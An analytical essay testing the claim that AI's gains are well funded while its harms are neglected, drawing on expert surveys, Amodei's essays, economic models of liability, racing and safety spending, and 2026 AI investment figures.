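# Whether AI's gains are well funded while its harms are neglected

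## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) brings gains, such as faster research and cheaper services, and harms, such as lost jobs and new weapons. People in AI policy often use the neglect claim to argue about how those who want to do good should divide their effort between the two. According to this claim, companies, investors and governments will pursue the gains without help because the gains are profitable. The claim also holds that preventing the harms is seldom profitable, so the harms get too little money and attention. Charitable funders cite the claim when they look for donors, and the head of at least one AI company has used a version of it to explain why he talks more about AI's danger than its promise.

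The claim has four steps:

1. AI's gains attract money because those who pay for them can keep much of the return.
2. AI's harms fall largely on people other than those who decide and profit.
3. Money and political attention therefore go to the gains.
4. An extra dollar or hour therefore does more good when someone spends it on the harms.

The most familiar part of the claim is about incentives. A company that sells a programming assistant collects subscriptions from people who find it useful, so investors have a reason to fund a better one. A pensioner who loses her savings to a caller with a cloned voice has no contract with the company that built the voice model, and the company's accounts don't include her loss. Economists call such a loss an external cost.

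Some expert opinion supports the idea that those most vulnerable to harm from AI are not those most responsible for addressing it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned. They may be right, but the mismatch alone does not establish it. Engineers and inspectors are responsible for bridges that other people drive across, as Saeri and colleagues more or less concede, and most bridges do not collapse. A developer's incentives depend on how much it loses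 when something goes wrong, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, and a survey of beliefs about vulnerability cannot determine that.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a short version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He was explaining why he and the company had said so little about AI's benefits, and one of his reasons was that they could make more difference to the risks. He wrote that powerful market forces drive the technology and "many (not all)" of its benefits, and that both seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. But the risks, he wrote, "are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood."

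In that passage, Amodei argues that effort changes the odds of harm more than the odds of benefit. This is not quite the neglect claim, because he does not discuss how much funding goes to work on the harms. Work on a harm might be well funded while the outcome still depends on what people do next, or it might have no funding and the harm might be impossible to prevent anyway.

The qualification "not all" matters because, on Amodei's own account, some of the gains need help too. He observes that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa by way of the market, but he expects that carrying AI-driven medicine to the poorest countries will take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. He describes 20% annual growth in the developing world as a dream scenario, not the default. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will structurally favour democracy and peace,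 and says that people who want that outcome will have to fight for it. Concluding that the gains are not neglected because the harms are therefore goes further than Amodei did.

Amodei still holds the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and has strengthened it in one respect. He keeps the first step by treating faster economic growth as almost guaranteed and any attempt to stop the technology as untenable. He also adds a point the 2024 passage lacked, about who bears the damage. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output that would help someone make a biological weapon, and for some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by switching its own classifiers off. Amodei calls this a "classic negative externalities problem" that no single company can solve.

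Amodei's account of politics has changed more. In 2024 he thought market forces would drive the benefits, while the risks needed attention. By 2026 he thought financial interests were working against efforts to address the risks. He writes that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest measures are hard to get adopted, and that US policymakers have largely rejected both the chip export controls and the judicious regulation that Anthropic asked for. The same essay also contains counterevidence. California and New York, with Anthropic's support, passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei also grants that the public is very concerned about AI, but says this concern had not yet changed policy.

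Amodei's position at Anthropic gives him an interest in this claim. Fortune (2026) described the later essay as, among other things, a very long piece of marketing, since many of the steps Anthropic has taken against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers value. This is a reason to discount Amodei's emphasis a little. The overlap is also a problem for the neglect claim, because if customers pay for reliability, some prevention is profitable, and companies will supply that part without any appeal to donors or governments.

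### Four kinds of harm

"AI's harms" is too broad a phrase to test. The evidence differs a good deal between kinds of harm, and four kinds are worth considering separately.

Economic harms are job loss, lower pay or worse work, and greater inequality caused by AI, for example when an accounting firm stops hiring graduates because software now does their work. Political harms are the concentration of power, mass surveillance, and deception or manipulation in public life using AI, for example when a government transcribes street conversations and sorts citizens by loyalty. Social harms are damage to people's health, relationships, skills or equal treatment from the use of AI, for example when a teenager withdraws from friends in favour of a chatbot. Security harms are cyberattacks, weapons development and loss of control over AI systems, for example when a model's output guides someone with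 no training in biology through producing a pathogen.

Several studies that bear on the neglect claim use a finer classification. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental risks; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. These domains are divided into 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, describes an earlier version with 23. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about all 24 subdomains, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses the taxonomy to map which risks government documents cover.

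The four kinds of harm match thirteen of the subdomains fairly well.

| Kind of harm | Closest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Economic | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Political | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; pollution of the information ecosystem |
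| Social | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups; overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Security | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; AI pursuing its own goals; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |

The other eleven fit less neatly. Fraud and loss of privacy belong to more than one kind, while environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems fall outside them all. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are causes of harm more than harms. Counting by domain can mislead, because the socioeconomic and environmental domain includes job loss, power centralization (the concentration of power and resources in those who own or control powerful AI) and the carbon emissions of data centers. A single figure for that domain combines economic, political and environmental harms. The 1,700 entries are descriptions of risks in documents,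 not a count of events that have happened.

The division matters because people who agree that harms are neglected disagree about which ones. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, gets outsized attention while models already in use urgently need governance. Many funders of AI safety worry more that long-term risks are neglected. Both could be right about the harms they know best, but an average across all four kinds would hide this.

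### Three meanings of "neglected"

The loosest test counts a harm as neglected if much less money is spent on preventing it than on developing AI. This is a poor test. Nearly every harm meets it because AI development is so expensive, and prevention doesn't need equal funding, just as a country doesn't need to spend as much on road safety as on cars.

A better comparison sets the effort devoted to a harm against its severity, meaning how many people it would hurt, how badly, and how likely it is. People who complain of neglect usually have this comparison in mind. But recommending more effort on a neglected harm also requires an estimate of marginal value, which is what one more dollar or hour would achieve.

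Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists three definitions of neglectedness used by people who compare charitable causes in general: more resources would create promising projects, you care about the cause much more than society does, or few people or dollars currently go to it. People tend to use the last two because they are easier to measure. According to Oesterheld, these two matter only as proxies for the value of the next dollar, which is hard to estimate from them because curves of diminishing returns can differ considerably in scale and shape.

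Suppose eliminating a harm altogether is worth V, and a yearly budget of r dollars eliminates a share p(r) of it. The next dollar is then worth V × p′(r), where p′(r) is the slope of the curve at the current budget. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide for people choosing careers, treats a logarithmic curve as the most plausible shape. On such a curve p′(r) = k/r, where k measures how easy the problem is to make progress on, so the next dollar is worth Vk/r. This is the basis for the guide's rule of thumb that, of two problems of similar size, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

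In an invented example, developers spend $500 billion a year on AI. Voice-cloning fraud would cost $2 billion a year if nobody resisted it, banks and police spend $1 billion resisting it, and k is 0.1. An engineered pandemic has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, and governments also spend $1 billion on preventing it. Both budgets are tiny compared with development spending, but only the pandemic budget is small compared with the harm it addresses. If k is also 0.1 for pandemics, the next dollar prevents $10 of damage there, against 20 cents for fraud, and following the neglect claim would direct money well. If nobody has found pandemic measures that work well, and k is only 0.002, the next dollar there also prevents just 20 cents of damage. Pandemic prevention would still be badly neglected relative to the severity of the harm, but more spending of the same sort would prevent less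 damage than it costs.

So the fourth step follows from the third only if the extra money could be spent usefully. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that the framework gives low funding too much weight. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises a related worry, that other funders may have stayed away because they know something you don't about a cause's importance or difficulty. It suggests looking for causes that lack money for reasons unrelated to their value. Preventing AI's harms may be such a cause. If a company ignores a harm because it falls on strangers, the company's inaction is no evidence that prevention would fail. The incentive steps, if they are true, therefore remove one of the standard reasons for doubting that an underfunded cause is worth funding.

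Real cases are messier than the invented one, partly because money and labor can be scarce at different times. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, itself a funder, asks other donors to support work against severe risks from AI. It argues that climate philanthropy was about 20 times larger than philanthropy for AI safety, and that outside donors could often find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grant of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. The size comparison does not account for the severity of AI's harms. The estimate of marginal value is more useful to a donor, but it comes from an organization seeking donors. It also depends partly on who is giving, because some policy groups need backers from their own country or political side, and some will not take most of their money from one source.

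*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, but lacked the staff to find and assess projects. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* similarly reports that most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. If that is right, the field was short of able people more than of money, and could accurately be called either neglected or well funded.

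### Attention and protection

Money and mentions are also imperfect signs of whether people are safer. General law may provide solid protection against a harm that no document about AI mentions. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the voice on the telephone is synthetic. Protection against biological weapons has a gap that a law could address without mentioning AI. Companies make DNA to order, and Amodei points out that in early 2026 no US federal rule required them to check orders for pathogens. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A screening law would protect people against an AI-assisted attack, but a search for laws on AI would probably miss it.

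General law can also have a gap that only AI makes dangerous. Amodei argues that recording everything people say in public in the United States would probably be constitutional, and that people used to be protected because sorting through the recordings was impossible. He is responding to the view that the Fourth Amendment already forbids mass surveillance.

Spending can mislead in the same way, because money counted as protection may fund a programme that does harm. 80,000 Hours describes Scared Straight, a programme that showed young offenders life in prison to frighten them into obeying the law. More than 30 US states adopted it. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, but their offending fell less than that of similar young people who did not take part. A Washington State research institute estimated that each dollar spent on the programme caused more than $200 of social harm.

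Testing the whole chain therefore requires several kinds of evidence. Economic theory can show which harms private funders have reason to ignore, while financial records and counts of research papers can show how much work each harm receives. Surveys and experiments can show how worried people are and whether worry about one harm displaces worry about another. Government documents can show what officials have promised to do, and election and lobbying records can show who pays to influence them. Case histories can show whether any of this work reached the people at risk.

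## What economic theory predicts

The first two steps of the neglect claim are about incentives, and a small model shows how incentives could leave a harm underfunded. Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that might cause an accident costing society D dollars. The company would bear a share φ of that cost, through lawsuits, lost sales and the like, and other people would bear the rest. Before the release, the company can spend s dollars on safety, which lowers the probability of an accident to p(s) = p₀e^(−ks), where p₀ is the probability if it spends nothing and k measures how fast spending reduces it.

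The company picks s to minimise its own expected cost, s + φp(s)D. Another dollar of safety work saves it φkp(s)D dollars of expected losses, so it keeps spending until that figure falls to one dollar. Solving φkp(s)D = 1 for s gives

s* = ln(φkp₀D) / k

whenever the result is positive. Otherwise even the first dollar would save the company no more than a dollar, and it spends nothing. Someone who cared equally about everybody's losses would do the same calculation with φ = 1.

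As a made-up example, suppose the accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $100 billion. Suppose also that k is 1 per billion dollars, so each billion spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

| Share of damage the company bears (φ) | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected damage | Damage the next dollar would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.30 billion | 1% | $3.30 billion | $1 |
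| 20% | $0.69 billion | 5% | $5.69 billion | $5 |
| 10% | nothing | 10% | $10 billion | $10 |

The company in the bottom row would lose $10 billion in an accident but still spends nothing on safety, because the first dollar it spent would reduce its expected losses by exactly a dollar.

The last column follows from the stopping rule. If φkp(s)D = 1, the next dollar prevents kp(s)D = 1/φ dollars of damage to society. A company that bears a fifth of the damage therefore stops spending on safety when another dollar would still prevent five dollars of damage. This is a good argument for the fourth step of the neglect claim, and it applies even if the company is careful and well informed.

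Donating to safety work doesn't always reduce the risk, though. Suppose a foundation gives $0.5 billion for the same safety work to the company that bears 20% of the cost. The company already accepted a 5% risk, so it cuts its own budget from $0.69 billion to $0.19 billion and the risk stays at 5%. The foundation's money has gone to the shareholders. A company that bears only 10% was spending nothing, so it has nothing to cut, and the foundation's first dollar prevents $10 of damage. On this account, donors do better to fund work that no company would have paid for. They might also do well by changing φ. A law that made the company in the middle row bear the whole cost would be worth $2.39 billion, the difference between the first two rows.

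### How companies come to bear harm

Liability is the obvious way to raise φ, but it works only if victims can identify which company's system was involved and persuade a court that it caused the loss, and if the company can pay. A company with $20 billion in total assets can't lose more than that, so it bears at most 20% of the loss from a $100 billion accident, however strict the law. If victims win only half the time, its expected share falls to 10%, and in the invented example the company then stops spending on safety altogether. Liability should therefore work best on moderate, traceable harms, and worst on damage that exceeds the company's assets.

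Insurance can make a company more or less careful. If the insurer inspects the company's precautions and lowers the premium as the risk falls, the company has the same reason to be careful as it did under the lawsuits. If the insurer can't observe precautions and charges everyone the same premium, an insured company saves nothing by being safe, and φ drops toward zero for whatever the policy covers. Under compulsory insurance, a company with $20 billion in assets could carry $100 billion of cover, and if the premium tracked its precautions, its effective share could rise well above 20%. But the insurer would have to price a risk with almost no history, which would be very hard for an engineered pandemic.

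Harm to a company's reputation reduces its sales only if customers learn of the harm, connect it to the right company and have an alternative. A bad enough accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry, so competitors may lose sales too. The company at fault has no reason to take their losses into account.

Customers who pay for reliability also pay for some safety work. If each dollar of safety work brings back v dollars in extra sales, its net price is 1 − v, and the formula becomes s* = ln(φkp₀D/(1 − v))/k. With v at 50 cents, the company that bears only 10% of the damage spends $0.69 billion, up from nothing. Halving the net price of safety has the same effect as doubling φ. The size of v depends on what the company sells. CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, points out that different ways of making money from AI may produce more or less demand for safety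 and security from users (CNAS 2026). A hospital choosing diagnostic software will presumably demand more reliability than someone choosing a free image generator. Safety work also raises sales only if customers notice it. Amodei's classifiers against biological weapons protect strangers at some cost to the service, so their v is probably close to zero.

The people at risk can also pay for protection. A bank that fears AI-assisted intrusions buys better defences, and security companies compete to sell them. This works only if potential victims know they are at risk and have money to spend, and if one buyer can be protected without everyone else getting the protection free. Stopping a pandemic fails the last condition because it is a public good. People benefit whether or not they pay, so each has reason to let others pay. Much safety research has the same problem, since a published method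 for controlling AI systems helps every developer, including those who contributed nothing.

### Customers and strangers

All these mechanisms raise φ most when the victim is a paying customer, who can identify the company, sue under her contract and cancel her subscription. A person with no connection to the company can't easily do any of this, and if the damage is spread thinly over millions of people, few of them lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. This gives a testable prediction that companies will attend to harms that fall on paying customers and neglect diffuse harms to third parties.

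| Kind of harm | Falls on a paying customer | Falls on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Few clear cases, since the buyer of labor-saving software gains from it | A graduate finds that firms no longer hire beginners |
| Political | A subscriber notices that a chatbot slants its political answers | Voters watch a faked video of a candidate |
| Social | A paying user gets dangerous medical advice | An employer's screening software rejects a job applicant unfairly |
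| Security | Intruders reach a client's data through its AI agent | A pathogen made with AI's help infects the public |

If the prediction is right, developers should put the least effort into economic harms, where hardly any of the victims are their customers. Among security harms, they should spend more, relative to the potential damage, on protecting customers' data than on preventing pandemics. Evidence that developers spend as much per dollar of expected damage to protect strangers as to protect customers would count against the prediction.

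Some customers don't notice that a product harms them, or like it anyway. A teenager who drops her friends for a chatbot spends more time on it, and the company may earn more as a result, so being a customer protects her very little. A large enough catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it along with everybody else, so companies have some reason to prevent one, although they would count only their own ruin. The prediction applies only to companies. Governments and donors can fund what companies leave out, but whether they do depends on politics and generosity, which this model doesn't cover.

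### What a race adds

So far the company has had no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a very simple model to show how competitors change things. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

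Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s. One team then considers lowering its safety level by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and its own success is worth e more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
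3. If it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so they stop at s = μ/(en), where the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, all teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity (e) removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to be the one whose AI fails, while the advantage from a given cut in safety stays the same.

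In this model, teams skimp on safety even though a disaster hurts nobody outside the race and wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain. Competition is therefore a second reason for underinvestment in safety, separate from harm to outsiders, and making companies pay for that harm might not be enough to fix it.

The assumptions are severe, since there is one finish line and one prize, and safety can only slow a team down. More recent models relax some of them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms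 to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how the head of a company could sincerely warn of disaster while spending billions to get there first. It would also explain why that person might ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

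Competition reduces the time available for safety research as well as the money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives researchers less time with each generation of systems before the next arrives, so they should be expected to know less about safety at every level of capability. Extra funding can only partly make up for this if experiments take months to run. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of the 24 risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that these dynamics would contribute to catastrophic harm within five years if organizations carried on as usual.

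In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate how much of the trouble comes from the race and how much comes from harm that companies don't bear. In the model, three labs race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three own, so each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates (in effect, φ is one third) and ignores losses to anyone outside the industry.

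Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Labs bound by a common rule would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by 0.25 points, enough to offset the loss from waiting. Racing labs require about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab ignores the hazard to the other two, and 7.5 come from the prize. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

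Making every lab count all the hazard it creates, while leaving the reward for speed in place, lowers the risk only to 33%. Removing the reward, while each lab still ignores two thirds of its hazard, lowers it to 12%. Liability alone looks inadequate on these figures, but they depend heavily on the starting point. Gan takes the 75% starting risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so some of the reward's importance comes from the assumptions. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, making labs count their own hazard slows them more than removing the reward does.

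The model also complicates the case for donating to safety research. If such research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. The foundation's grant in the first example lost more of its benefit in a similar way.

Critics doubt that there is a race of this kind. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy one another's discoveries, and that AI products have few of the network effects (becoming more useful as more people use them) that would let the first company keep its lead. If this is right, the prize for arriving first is smaller than in the models, which would lower the risk. When Gan makes arrival dates half as decisive,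 the risk drops from 75% to 49%. However, the article also argues that treating AI as a race encourages people to value speed over caution, so executives who wrongly believe that the winner takes all would still cut corners.

Rivalry does not always lead to recklessness, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. If it is high enough, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not. This restraint does not require government involvement, and Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier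 still if the firms took some account of society's losses.

This is an exception to the neglect claim, and it applies to the security harms that many people fear most. It is narrow, because the disaster must be one that would destroy the firms themselves, and they must recognise the risk. It also depends on what rivals can see. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information makes matters worse. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, knowing everyone's ability raises the risk from 50% to 67%. The difference seems to come from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI companies are closer to firms that can respond to each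 other month by month, and such firms can also reward restraint.

### The benefits that markets leave out

The first step of the neglect claim is that those who pay for AI's gains can keep much of the return. For innovation in general, this appears to be false. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the social value of their innovations. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he repeated the estimate for major US industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction. Most of the value goes to customers through lower prices and better products.

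Developers can profit even if they capture only a small share of an invention's value to society. If they capture 2%, an invention worth $1 trillion earns them $20 billion, which would cover $10 billion of development. So Amodei could still be right that market forces drive many of AI's benefits. But an invention worth $100 billion that costs the same to develop would earn only $2 billion, and no investor would fund it, even though society would gain ten times what it cost. Markets therefore underfund benefits, as they do safety, because developers capture only a small share of the value.

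The problem is worst for people who can't pay much. Suppose an AI system could design a drug that would save a million people who can afford $5 each. The maker could collect at most $5 million, so if the trials cost $50 million, it wouldn't develop the drug. Investment depends much more on what patients can pay than on how much they would benefit, so a richer group with a much less serious illness would attract it easily.

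Suppose an innovator keeps a share a of the social return on each extra dollar it invests. It invests until the return it keeps on the next dollar equals one dollar, at which point that dollar would produce 1/a dollars of value for society. In the safety model, the next dollar of safety work prevents 1/φ dollars of damage, where φ is the share of the harm the company bears, provided the company is already spending something on safety. The fourth step of the neglect claim is therefore true only if companies bear a smaller share of the harm than they keep of the gain (φ < a). If a were 2%, the next dollar spent on benefits would yield $50 for society. In the invented example, even the first dollar of safety work prevents only $10 of damage, so a donor should fund the benefits.

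I would not put much weight on the $50, and a donor shouldn't either.

The 2% is an average over decades of innovation of every kind, but the comparison depends on the return on the next dollar spent on AI. Companies also invest partly to take customers from one another. In Gan's race, someone wins the prize however fast the competitors move, so spending more to win it sooner brings a private return without a matching gain to society. Where that motive is strong, development may attract too much money even though innovators keep little of the total value.

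A low φ shows that preventing a harm is underfunded relative to the ideal, but the same can be true of providing a benefit, so donors still have to compare marginal values to decide which deserves the next dollar. A donor can easily choose between pandemic prevention and a faster coding assistant. Choosing between pandemic prevention and drugs for people who can't afford them is much harder, and the claim that harms are neglected doesn't settle it.

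### How much prevention would be worth buying

Economists have also tried to calculate how much society should spend to reduce AI's risks, leaving aside who has the incentive to do so. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a one-time risk of human extinction at the end of a decade. A typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. As in the company's problem, the risk falls exponentially with spending, but some of it remains no matter how much anyone spends.

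A rough version of the calculation multiplies three numbers. Jones supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% (a ratio of 0.01), that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times their yearly consumption. The last figure follows from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by 180 gives 1.8%, which could justify spending nearly 2% of GDP a year.

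The full model gives much larger figures. In its baseline, spending can lower the 1% risk to 0.5% at most, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At the $85,000 of GDP per person that Jones uses, that is about $13,400 per American per year. This gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP per year.

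Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, however, it was zero because, as with the company that bore only 10% of the damage, even the first dollar would achieve less than it cost. At the baseline values, the first dollar's benefit is about three times its cost. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the benefit would be less than the cost, and the best budget would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

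The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it of any input to Jones's model. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value in between equally likely. Donors can therefore conclude from the high average that prevention would be worth a great deal if money could buy it, but not that money can buy it. The model also compares safety with ordinary consumption, so it can't show whether safety is a better use of money than medicine for the poor. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality, which is a reason to weigh some of AI's neglected benefits against its risks.

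Shulman and Thornley reach the same broad conclusion without relying on Jones's model. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, even if they have no special concern for the distant future.

Avoiding some harms also requires waiting, which means giving up early revenue. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in work that Jones cites, show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are irreversible, and that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the dangers over time. Markets are poorly suited to correcting such harms because the company that releases early collects the revenue, while everyone shares the benefit of being able to learn first and change course. Lawsuits can compensate people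 for an irreversible harm but can't restore what they lost.

Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Gan (2026) considers a version of that question in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asking whether a lab that must devote more computing power to safety should take it from its customers or from its research on more capable models. The lab initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. A regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, or delaying any milestone by more than a year.

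Taking computing power from customers or from capability research supports the same amount of extra safety research. Taking it from capability research also slows the lab, so safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for the finished system, and for the computing power the lab will release once the system no longer needs improving. The better choice therefore depends on how much of that power customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's total after the takeoff period, it is better to take the extra power from customers now. Below that level, capability research should contribute too.

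If the extra safety work comes at the expense of service to customers, and most of it is done early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These would be large reductions for about two months' worth of service to customers, but the model can't serve as evidence of the marginal value of safety research. Gan again takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and he sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce the risk to 40%, which is also the group's judgment. He says these are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. The model also leaves out rivals' responses and assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

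It also assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its computing power. A regulator can count chips, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Genuine safety research can also make a model more capable, and a lab under competitive pressure would have a strong incentive to choose safety projects that have this effect.

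## Financial records of AI development

There is little doubt that AI's gains are well funded, at least in the sense that companies and investors are spending heavily on AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. It is less clear which gains this money pays for and how long the spending will last.

### Investment, capital spending and debt

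Private investment is usually measured from records of deals in which unlisted companies sell stakes directly to investors. Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, uses data from CB Insights to show that AI companies raised $495.5 billion between January and September 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI raised $132 billion of this and Anthropic $95 billion, together nearly half the total. The number of AI deals fell by 21% over the same period, so a startup with a modest plan, such as a tutoring program for village schools, may not have found it any easier to attract investors.

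CB Insights and Crunchbase report similar totals for AI venture funding in the third quarter, $103.3 billion and $102 billion. Their totals for all startups differ more, so AI's share of venture funding was either 55% or 64%, depending on the database. The share was higher in the United States, where AI companies took 86% of venture money in the first half of the year, according to PitchBook figures in SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). Some of this may be relabeling. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which reports the Crunchbase figures, lists wider use of the AI label among the effects of the boom.

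The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, gives a broader measure. It puts corporate AI investment in 2025 at $581.7 billion, including $344.7 billion in private investment and $214.4 billion in mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners, who may not spend it on AI.

Capital spending is what companies pay for long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest spenders' total at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. For the full year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

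These companies used to pay for such projects comfortably out of their profits. Now some spend more cash than their businesses bring in, even though customers have reserved computing power as far ahead as 2028, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). They are covering the difference with outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, as Axios reported in June in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). By late November the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

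Adding these figures together would count the same money several times. Suppose a cloud company sells $10 billion of bonds and invests the proceeds in an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends the $10 billion renting the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company uses the rent to build another data center. The records would then show $10 billion of borrowing, $10 billion of private investment, $10 billion of laboratory costs and $10 billion of capital spending. These add up to $40 billion, but the bondholders put in only $10 billion.

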